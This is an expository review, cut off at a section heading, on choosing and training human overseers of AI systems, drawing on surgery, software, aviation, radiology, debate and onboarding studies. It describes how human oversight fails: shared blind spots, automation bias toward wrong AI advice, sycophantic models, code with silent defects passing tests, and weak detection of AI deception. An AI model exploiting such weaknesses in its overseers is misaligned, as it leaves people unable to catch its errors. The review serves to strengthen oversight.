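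According to *Disrupted Routines*, the Psych Safety website's summary of the resulting 2001 paper, the successful hospitals differed from the others in how their teams learned. At these hospitals, the surgeon chose the team carefully and explained why the change was worth making. The whole team rehearsed without a patient, treated the first operations as trials, reviewed the cases and data together afterwards, and adjusted what they did next time. Success was not associated with a hospital's size, resources, academic status, record of innovation or support from senior management. However, all the departments were among the best in the country, so there may have been too little variation for such factors to matter.

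The researchers compared the seven most successful hospitals with the seven least successful. Staff could speak up during the early operations without fear of punishment, a condition known as psychological safety, at all seven of the top hospitals but only two of the bottom seven. Surgeons actively coached their teams at all seven of the top hospitals and one of the bottom seven. At six of the top seven, team members remembered the surgeon saying that he needed to hear from them. Cath Lab Digest's introduction to its interview with Edmondson, *Shortening Team Learning Curve* (2002), contrasts people who set out to do the operation together with a surgeon who does it with interchangeable helpers.

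One result goes against the simplest version of the team view. The researchers expected that keeping the same people on a team would help it succeed, but did not find that it did. Six months is a short time, though, and a stable team whose members never question the surgeon may have little to gain from staying together.

*Speaking Up in the Operating Room* (Edmondson, 2003) again found that coaching by the leader and ease of speaking up were associated with success, and also found this for contact with people outside the team. The paper is a further analysis of operating-room teams adopting the same technology, again 16 of them, so it mainly adds detail rather than independent confirmation. Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano ran no statistical tests in the 2001 paper because the sample was too small, and they called their ideas speculative. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people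 find it easier to speak freely when operations are going well.

The study remains relevant to AI because the balloon changed how the surgeon and the rest of the team depended on one another. Edmondson (2003) argues in *Framing for Learning* that a new technology is especially hard to introduce when it causes this kind of change. An AI system that reads scans first does so too. The radiologist needs the safety officer's figures on where the system has been failing, and the safety officer needs radiologists to report odd readings that they could correct without telling anyone.

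### Faster operations and unchanged outcomes

Other surgical studies measure shared experience directly. In *Individual Experience and Experience Working Together*, Reagans, Argote and Brooks (2005) examined joint replacements at a teaching hospital. They distinguished each person's own experience, the hospital's overall experience, and team members' experience of working with one another. Each kind contributed to how quickly the team finished, even when the researchers controlled for the other two. Experts who have never worked together therefore lack a kind of experience that affects a team's speed.

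*Learning to Work Together* (2023) gives shared experience an even larger role. The paper covers teams of cardiologists, nurses and technicians at hospitals across the United States who began fitting a new kind of stent, a tube that holds open a narrowed artery, in 2003. Teams that had fitted more of these stents together needed less time and less paid labour per case. Individual experience with the stents brought no such gain after the analysis controlled for other factors. Clinical outcomes did not vary with how much the team had worked together. An effect on rare complications might be too small to detect, but the result suggests that faster teams are not necessarily safer.

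In *What Operating Rooms Can Teach Leaders About Team Design*, García Romero and Caserta (2026) used the largest surgical dataset, covering 77,482 operations at a Madrid hospital from 2016 to 2019, to build a model that predicts how long each operation would take. The model became significantly more accurate when they added information about the staff, including how often those staff had worked together. Clinically similar operations could differ by 20 to 40 minutes, a gap that García Romero and Caserta attribute to the team.

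The hospital then tried new staffing rules for six months in four surgical services, which handled a quarter of its cases. Readmissions fell from 12 to 5 per 1,000 procedures, and near misses, which are mistakes caught before they hurt the patient, fell from 2 to 1 per 1,000. García Romero and Caserta mention no comparison group, and the hospital changed several things at once. The numbers are also small. At the hospital's earlier volume, the four services would have performed about 2,400 operations in six months, so near misses would have fallen from about five to about two, which could easily be chance.

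Near misses are also hard to interpret because a mistake counts as one only if staff catch it. A fall in near misses can mean that staff made fewer mistakes or that they caught fewer. Likewise, if an oversight team reports fewer flawed outputs after a reorganisation, the AI system may have produced fewer or the team may have caught fewer, and only a test with known errors can show which.

Across surgery, team familiarity has a clearer effect on operating time than on harm to patients. Incision's *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, an article from a company that works with surgical teams, summarises a 2022 review in which familiar teams cut operating time by 8% to 16%. The evidence it reports on patient outcomes is mixed. In one study of hip and knee replacements, the readmission rate was 13.2% with inconsistent pairings of surgeon and nurse and 10.0% with consistent ones. A breast reconstruction study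 linked unfamiliar teams to more infections and repeat operations, while other studies found no significant link with complications. Cardiac teams that routinely worked together made fewer errors, which is closer to what oversight requires.

### Software defects

Huckman, Staats and Upton studied projects at Wipro, an Indian software company whose personnel records showed who had worked with whom. In a 2013 article, Huckman and Staats reported that across 1,004 projects and 11,376 employees, a 50% increase in team members' familiarity with one another was associated with 19% fewer defects and 30% smaller deviations from budget.

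Familiarity predicted performance better than the individual experience of team members or project managers did. Huckman and colleagues still found that teams did better when their members had spent longer in their particular roles, but they found no consistent link between performance and years at the firm. For an oversight team, the equivalent of role experience would be years spent reviewing output.

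The Wipro data come from ordinary business, not an experiment, and managers may keep teams together because they are good. The defect count also leaves out defects that nobody found. Programmers both write and check the code, so a familiar team might have fewer defects because its members misunderstood each other less often while writing. An overseer of an AI system doesn't write the output, so only the benefit from better checking would carry over, and the 19% figure does not show how large that benefit is.

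Familiarity among teammates seems to matter most where coordination is hard. *Familiarity, Complexity, and Team Performance in Geographically Distributed Software Development* (Espinosa and colleagues, 2007) found that it helped more in large or dispersed teams, and when members knew less about the task. That could make it useful to overseers who have just received an unfamiliar system. Staats's *Unpacking Team Familiarity*, a study of outsourced software projects, found that familiarity gained by working in the same location improved performance significantly more than familiarity gained by working together across locations.

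### Crews on their first day together

In the NTSB review of aviation accidents, 11 of the 15 accidents for which the information existed (73%) happened on the first day the captain and first officer had flown together. Seven of 16 (44%) happened on their first flight together.

To interpret these percentages, we need to know how often crews are new to each other. The board estimated this by asking four airlines how long their pairings lasted on average and taking the inverse. If a pairing lasts about 3.3 days, for example, roughly 30% of days are first days. At the two airlines with figures for days, first days made up 6.8% and 30.3% of days. Across all four airlines, first flights made up 2.8% to 10.5% of flights. Even at 30.3%, an accident was about six times as likely on a first day as on a later one.

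With 15 accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the 73% runs from about 48% to 89%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The comparison is still rough, because the board had no information on the first day for 22 of the 37 cases and the airline figures come from a single month in 1993, after all the accidents. More than half of the first officers were also in their first year in the role. New first officers have flown with fewer captains, so it is hard to separate unfamiliarity from inexperience, as the claim about equally experienced strangers requires. Huckman and Staats quote the 73% as if it applied to commercial aviation incidents in general, a much broader claim than 15 crew-related accidents can support.

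A simulator study supports the same conclusion with better controls. In 1986, NASA researchers gave crews the same scripted flight, and crews who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors than the others. Huckman and Staats report that tired crews who knew each other made about half as many errors as rested crews who did not. This result is more relevant to an employer of overseers than the surgical timings, although the pilots were flying an aircraft, not reviewing a machine's finished work.

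### When a team becomes too familiar

Teams that stay together for a long time may stop learning from anyone else. Huckman and Staats mention research in which long-standing teams became stale, and a study of professional basketball in which familiarity between players reduced bad passes up to a point, after which errors increased. Errors may have increased because opponents learned to predict the players' moves, which has no obvious counterpart in oversight. But the Madrid hospital also decided against permanent teams.

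García Romero and Caserta used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists developed to measure market concentration. An employee's index is the sum of the squared shares of work done with each teammate. If a nurse does all her work with one colleague, her index is 1. If she divides it equally among ten, it is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. The hospital gave more varied teammates to staff who had worked mostly with the same few people, and more continuity to those who had worked with too many. The surgeon and a few key colleagues stayed together while others rotated. In general surgery, the time between operations fell by 22%, though this again measures speed.

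Mixing people also has drawbacks. In their study of changing projects at Wipro, Huckman and Staats found that teams of people with different backgrounds coped worse when the customer changed the requirements. Teams did better if each member had varied experience. Familiarity only sometimes helped teams manage differences between members.

### Whether two reviewers see the same errors

For an oversight team, the main danger of too much similarity is that everyone misses the same flaws. Suppose that two people review each AI output and that each misses 30% of the flawed ones. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they have identical blind spots, both miss the same 30% and the second reviewer adds nothing. Most pairs will fall somewhere in between:

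share that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

Here m is each reviewer's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when they miss cases independently and 1 when they miss exactly the same cases.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 30% | Both miss, if each misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 4% |
| 0.25 | about 14% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 12% |
| 1 | 30% | 20% |

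If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they let through 12% of flaws, more than the 9% let through by two weaker reviewers whose misses are independent. A team could therefore get worse even as every member improves, if they all learn to look in the same places.

Reviewers can share blind spots even if they have never met. Suppose that 80 of 100 flaws are fairly obvious and each reviewer misses 15% of them, while the other 20 are well disguised and each reviewer misses 90%. Each reviewer misses 30 flaws in total. Even if they work separately, both will miss about 18 of the same flaws, twice the 9 that multiplying their overall miss rates would suggest. This overlap is likely with AI output, because both reviewers find the same fluent paragraph reassuring and miss the same cue that the interface hides. The EU's requirement that two people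 separately verify a biometric match protects against one person copying the other, but both could still accept the same false match.

Familiarity may increase the overlap further, because colleagues teach each other their shortcuts as well as what to check. If a whole team accepts the rule that code is correct once it passes its tests, every member will miss the same silent defects. Dhanorkar and colleagues found this rule among developers who supervise agents.

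When one reviewer notices a flaw but doesn't mention it, the result is the same as if both had missed it. Suppose one of the two independent reviewers is junior. The senior reviewer misses 30% of flaws, and the junior one catches 70% of these, or 21% of all flaws. If the junior reviewer mentions only half of them, the team lets through the 9% that neither noticed plus the 10.5% that went unmentioned. The total is 19.5%, the same as if the correlation had been 0.5. A manager who saw only the team's decisions couldn't tell whether the reviewers needed different knowledge or a better relationship.

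Adding a reviewer also adds false alarms. If either person's flag is enough to stop an output, and each wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs independently, the pair will stop almost 10% of sound outputs. But detection rises from 70% to 91%, which is enough to raise their combined sensitivity (d′) from about 2.2 to about 2.6. Reviewers who make identical judgements don't get this improvement.

It is sensible for overseers to record their judgements separately before comparing them. This preserves whatever independence they have, and familiarity can then help where it is most likely to be useful, in getting a doubtful colleague to speak and the others to listen. Organisations can also pair people with different backgrounds, or rotate one member of a stable pair. These suggestions are inferred from arithmetic and from other fields. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how many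 AI errors overseers miss in groups that have worked together before and in groups that have not.

In such an experiment, researchers could take overseers of equal individual skill, have half practise in fixed pairs and half with a new partner each time, and then give everyone outputs with seeded errors. Each person would record a judgement before and after talking to their partner. Comparing the two sets of judgements would show whether fixed pairs catch more errors because they notice different flaws or because they are quicker to tell each other about them.

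## The view that overseers need to know the subject more than the tool

AI errors can look like correct output, so overseers have to compare an answer with what they already know, or at least know what to look up. Two overseers who know each other well and speak freely will still approve an invented drug interaction if neither knows any pharmacology. They may learn from using a tool that it is weak on dosages, but they won't learn from this whether 40 milligrams of a particular drug is too much. If domain expertise matters most, a hospital should choose a pharmacist who has never used the system over an experienced user who has never studied medicine.

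### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Large-scale evidence for this view comes from programming, though it concerns task success rather than missed errors. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model used each transcript to rate the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and which of the two tended to correct the other.

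The rating reflected a person's expertise in the task, whatever their job. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking their first question about the Rust language counts as a beginner.

A session counted as a "verified success" if the model classified the user's aim as achieved and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation. A session "hit trouble" if it contained something like an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation.

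| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, which may be because of how users and Claude divided the work in the sessions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. To plan well, users have to know the subject well enough to ask for the right thing and recognise when they haven't got it. Much of what a master knows beyond that is how to carry out the work, which Claude mostly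 handled.

Mastery of the subject may matter more for oversight. An accountant with working knowledge will notice a balance that doesn't add up, but it may take an expert to notice a lease in the wrong category when the totals are fine. If nobody notices the error, the session can still count as a success, since Anthropic accepts passing tests as hard evidence of success and code with a silent defect passes them. Experts also have more to check, since each of their prompts led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices.

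Claude inferred both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which weakens the comparison. A user may look like an expert because the session went smoothly, and a competent person may look like a novice when the agent misunderstands them. Anthropic reports that its classifiers mostly agreed with a stronger model, but two models can make the same mistake. Testing each person's knowledge before the session would separate the two measures. The troubled sessions are also hard to compare, because the experts' sessions had about twice the estimated value of the novices', so the two groups probably got stuck on different problems.

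Professional programmers reached verified success in 34% of the sessions that produced code, only slightly more than the 29% for people in other occupations. Someone who reviews code still needs programming knowledge, because for a reviewer the code is the subject. In one study, catching silent defects was associated with proficiency in Python but not with experience with agents.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

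In radiology, researchers can compare each reading with a reference answer. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and earlier use of AI tools all failed to predict who gained from the AI. This result challenges both the view that competence comes from knowing the subject and the view that it comes from knowing the tool.

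Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from AI either. Other studies can easily suggest that they do, because of regression to the mean. A radiologist who misjudges a case through bad luck will probably do better on it next time, with or without AI, so a study can mistake that improvement for an effect of AI. Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring unaided skill on one set of cases and the gain from AI on another.

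An employer, however, cares more about who reads best with the AI than about who gains most from it. The study offers more support for expertise on this measure, because radiologists who read more accurately without AI generally read more accurately with it too. All 140 participants were also qualified well beyond the novice level, where Anthropic found the largest difference.

The average gain is also a poor guide to who resists a serious AI error, because such errors were rare. The AI's probability was less than 20 points off in 176,130 of the judgements analysed and more than 80 points off in only 371. In those 371, radiologists' estimates got worse by almost 17 points.

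Experiments with deliberately wrong advice show a clearer effect of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The review reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

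The two groups therefore performed almost equally well when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced, but still in fewer than half of the cases. If the advice were wrong once in 100 cases, the very experienced readers would be right about 82% of the time overall and the inexperienced about 79%.

Later studies had similar results, though they were small. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the software had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers were certain that nothing was wrong in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers were certain in 63% of readings both with and without AI. AI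 did raise the inexperienced readers' detection rate from 69% to 100%. Their false-alarm rate also rose, from 19% to 34%, but that change could be due to chance. The study examined false positives, so its results don't show who would notice an aneurysm that the software had missed.

Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77% of cases when the AI's estimate of cancer risk was sound, but in only 45% when it was wrong. Among residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, the figure fell only from 91% to 89%. These residents were also in their fourth or fifth year, so the rotation may not explain the difference. All the residents read descriptions of scans instead of the scans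 themselves, which removes much of the difficulty of the job.

The people who gain most from correct AI advice may also lose most from wrong advice, as *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* observes of junior doctors. A correct suggestion supplies knowledge they lack, and they need the same knowledge to reject a wrong one. An organisation that gives AI to its least experienced staff could raise its average accuracy but lose much of its protection against the system's mistakes.

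### Experts who did the work again

Knowing a subject doesn't teach someone how to supervise an AI system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which 12 psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. All of them had graded tests before. They had 20 minutes to check the marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each.

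Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. Participants in all four groups later described this as inefficient. One knew the job was to oversee the AI but "reverted to old habits of grading exams" when faced with the familiar layout. Others felt bored or useless.

On reflection, the groups preferred to focus on some of the tests. They suggested checking answers with no marks or full marks, unusual answers, and students who had failed because of the AI's marking. When they designed their own interfaces, two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark, because having it led them to grade again. One also separated finding errors from fixing them.

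Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors participants caught, so regrading may have worked better than the methods participants came to prefer. Grading an answer independently gives some protection against automation bias, but regrading everything takes as long as grading without AI.

Subject experts can also bring their profession's loyalties to oversight. One participant felt bad about taking away marks that the AI had wrongly awarded. Another was content to focus on overly harsh grading, reasoning that extra points don't hurt a student. An overseer with such sympathies may recognise an error and still not correct it.

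### The case for specialists in AI failure

Instead of retraining subject experts, an organisation could hire specialists in how AI systems fail. These specialists would know how to sample outputs, compare results across many cases and test whether a system changes its answer when someone rewords the question. They could notice without a psychology degree that two nearly identical answers received different marks, or that longer answers get higher marks. They would also have no previous job to go back to doing, and they could work with several teams.

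This approach fails when the system is consistently wrong. If an AI grader applies a mistaken marking rule to every student, its marks will pass any consistency check. A failure specialist might find the rule suspicious, but it takes someone who knows the subject to confirm that it is wrong. Nobody appears to have tested failure specialists against subject experts on the same outputs, so the case for failure specialists still rests mainly on reasoning rather than evidence.

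### Helping non-experts to judge

Subject experts are scarce, and in some fields AI systems may come to know more than any of them. Researchers in scalable oversight study how people can supervise systems more capable than they are. They hope that non-experts with the right assistance could judge work they couldn't have done themselves.

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could question a language model did better on difficult questions than people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and offered a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one turn with the model. Some may have answered when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't, a strategy that stops working once the model can answer every question they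 can.

Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants discussed the questions with an AI model that they knew was usually right. This raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answer every time.

The model was wrong on one of each person's four questions, or 192 times in all. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of these cases, fewer than the 96 they could expect from tossing a coin. In 20 of the 72, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both, which is the sort of probing a failure specialist would do.

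The participants rejected 37.5% of the model's wrong answers and about 18% of its right ones. That gives a signal-detection sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.6, compared with about 2.2 for the hypothetical Reviewer A. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate overall.

Debate develops this idea further by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person decides between them, in the hope that each debater will expose the other's errors. Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that judges were more accurate with debate than with a single consultant who argued for a right or wrong answer assigned at random. In that study, the debaters could offer evidence from a text that the judge couldn't read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found debate better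 than a single adviser, and its human judges were right about 70% of the time after a debate.

The newest experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific topics that few people know about. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single AI adviser barely changed it (51% before, 49% after). Combining several judges in a weighted vote worked best, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%.

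These gains look smaller beside the 50% accuracy that guessing would give. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, so debate mostly brought judges from below chance to a little above it. Even with the best method, judges got a third of their decisions wrong.

Other forms of assistance share the weakness of Recchia's conversations. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave lay participants questions on which an AI model had little confidence, along with its two most likely answers and explanations for them. The participants' accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, roughly matching the AI's. They improved by 17 points where the AI was right but by only 5 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into smaller parts.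 This helped with long documents and some factual questions but not with detecting deception, perhaps because the parts were about the content of a conversation rather than whether the AI was being deceptive.

### Whom to hire and how to mix a team

An employer persuaded by the case for domain expertise should hire people with at least a working command of the subject, and test that command without the tool. Years in the profession are a poor substitute for the test, since unaided accuracy on a sample of cases was a better guide to performance with AI in Yu's study. Where a missed error could kill someone, the radiology experiments support assigning senior people to the outputs that matter most. These reviewers will still need clear instructions on what to check, or they may spend their time redoing the machine's work.

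Whether a team should add a failure specialist or a second subject expert depends on the mix of errors. Suppose that a subject expert catches 70% of flaws that require subject knowledge and 40% of flaws that show up as patterns across outputs, while a specialist catches 10% of the first kind and 80% of the second. If both kinds are equally common, the expert alone catches 55% of all flaws and the specialist 45%. If reviewers' misses are independent within each kind, two experts together catch 77.5%, while an expert and a specialist catch 80.5%, so the specialist is the better second hire despite catching fewer flaws alone. Two experts are better once more than about 57% of flaws require subject knowledge. These rates are invented, but an organisation could estimate its own from errors it has already found.

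Employers should use assisted non-experts only if qualified people are unavailable, and should first check that they do better than accepting every output. Several people who judge separately and then combine their votes look safer than one person with a persuasive AI adviser. Letting them discuss the case before voting is riskier. In Carro's panels of similar judges, some of which were made up of language models, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern.

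Sometimes a team has several experts who each understand only part of the problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using the partial judgements that such people can make. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's illness but still be sure that it isn't heart disease. If every question has K possible answers, and each expert rules out one wrong answer chosen at random, then:

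system's accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of its answers that experts rule out

If each case has four possible diagnoses and an expert rules out one, a system whose answer is ruled out 5% of the time is right about 85% of the time. The hospital can estimate this even if nobody on the team knows all the correct diagnoses. But ruling out one diagnosis per case catches only a third of the system's wrong answers, so protecting individual patients would take several specialists from different fields.

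## The view that overseers must be trained and tested deliberately

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F-18. In automatic mode, Patriot detects a target, classifies it and fires unless the crew stops it, so the crew's job is mostly oversight. The crews had completed their training, but John Hawley argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that it had not prepared them for this job. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and, after the incidents, led the Army's efforts to improve its operators' vigilance.

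The system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders wanted a second look before any further launch, so they had units keep their launchers on standby. In the second incident, radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but the units were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know or did not remember that the order would cause a launch. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit the F-18.

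The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Instructors had judged readiness by whether trainees carried out set procedures, so a crew could qualify without showing that it could tell when the system was wrong. Crews could not have learned this from experience either. Hawley counts only 11 engagements in the war, including these two, and a general described the work to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the same general complained of the crews' "unwarranted trust in automation".

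Overseers of a reliable AI system see few failures, and nobody tells them when they approve one. People who favour deliberate training conclude that an organisation has to create the failures and feedback that daily work does not provide.

After 2003, the Army added incidents like these to its courses and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop module that researchers later built for less experienced crew members. But Hawley reports that courses barely got longer and that operators still changed jobs before they were proficient. In tests of new software, similar mistakes recurred, especially when events did not follow the script. He is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this job, and thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise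 a complex automated system reliably.

### Physicians who had taken a course on AI

A general course on AI is probably the easiest kind of training to provide. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of how physicians who had taken such a course cope with bad advice. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

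*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

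These averages understate the harm from the errors because they include the three cases on which both groups had sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those, it scored only about 62% on the cases with planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the errors probably lowered the scores of the physicians who read them by more than the averages suggest.

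The trial shows that physicians remained vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of instruction, some of it on critical evaluation. The course may still have helped. Every participant had taken it, so the trial could not show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take it or not, then give both groups sound and flawed advice. They would also need to record how many errors the physicians noticed, because this trial scored the quality of their diagnoses instead.

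### Knowing about AI and checking its output

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts experiments on AI errors by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. An overseer may doubt AI in general but not check the output in front of them, or check it and still accept it. Training can therefore improve overseers' answers on a questionnaire without improving their oversight at work.

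*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise in which people acted as a language model being trained. The 141 people who did the exercise rated their own AI literacy higher than the 133 in a control group did, with average scores of 55.2 and 51.4. But people who feel more knowledgeable may not catch more errors.

A workshop described in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) changed how students used AI during a science task. Those who had attended were less likely than a control group to accept suggested prompts that were too vague to get a good answer. When they did accept one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the control group. Measuring this behavior is closer to measuring oversight than a literacy score is, although a follow-up question to the same model may only produce a second wrong answer.

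Other training has had less success. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, gave 60 people either general training in prompting or training focused on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Participants ranked options in survival problems, first alone and then with an AI assistant. When a participant's mistakes carried over into the assistant's replies, both the advice and the final ranking got worse. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that prompting skill and AI literacy may not be enough for people to get independent advice.

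Overseers can fail for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. An employer might therefore get more corrections by making them easier to enter than by adding more training.

### Teaching people where a model fails

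Onboarding is training on the particular model that people will use, and it aims to show them when to rely on it. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a procedure that trainees repeat for each of a series of examples:

1. The trainee decides on the example with the AI's help.
2. The trainee learns whether they and the AI were right.
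3. The software shows what similar cases have in common.
4. The trainee writes down when to trust the AI on such cases.

An algorithm chooses the examples. It assumes that people treat a new case the way they learned to treat similar ones, and fall back on habit when they have seen nothing like it. At each step, it adds the example that would most reduce the mistakes of a person who behaves this way.

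Mozannar and colleagues tested the procedure on crowd workers who answered questions about passages of text. The algorithm had chosen the training examples to reveal where the AI went wrong, but only around half of the workers who took the training worked this out. Those workers performed better, though they may also have been more attentive people who would have done better anyway.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to write the lessons with software. An algorithm looks for groups of cases on which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group and revises the description against counterexamples. The researchers tried this on two tasks, finding traffic lights in blurred road photographs and answering multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The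 table gives the share of correct answers.

| | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, plus advice on each case about whether to use the AI | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Advice on each case, no onboarding | 81.4% | 69.8% |

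Onboarding improved accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 points and helped people decide faster, but it made no difference on the questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5 was much better at the questions than the participants were, and because its explanations often made its uncertainty obvious even to people without training. On the traffic lights, people who had the onboarding chose the AI's answer 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% for those who hadn't. Part of the accuracy gain may therefore have come from accepting more good advice, so the result doesn't show that people caught more errors.

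Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why onboarding had not worked with language models. They judge whether a group of similar cases is worth teaching by two quantities:

coverage = flawed outputs in the group ÷ all flawed outputs

error ratio = flawed outputs in the group ÷ sound outputs in the group

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 hospital letters, 50 of them flawed. If 40 letters concern children and 20 of these are flawed, this group covers 40% of the flaws and has an error ratio of 1. A warning about these letters is useful because they are few and half are flawed. If 600 letters are long and 45 of these are flawed, a warning about long letters would cover 90% of the flaws. But the error ratio would be only 0.08, and the overseer would have to treat most of the work as suspect.

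Stringham and colleagues looked for groups of problems with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model fails at least one time in three. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. Someone who learned to recognize that group perfectly would still have no warning of almost 89% of GPT-4o's errors. If this pattern holds as models improve, onboarding will have less to teach, and the remaining errors will be harder to anticipate.

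Finding the groups automatically was also difficult. One method came close to recovering the failure patterns the researchers already knew about, but the method from the 2023 experiment did not. In a user study, people who learned the patterns became better at predicting when the model would fail, although this training had not made them more accurate when working with the model. Stringham and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor test, because a person may rightly distrust an answer without being able to supply a better one. An overseer who can pass the case to an expert doesn't need to supply the better answer.

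### Practising on failures

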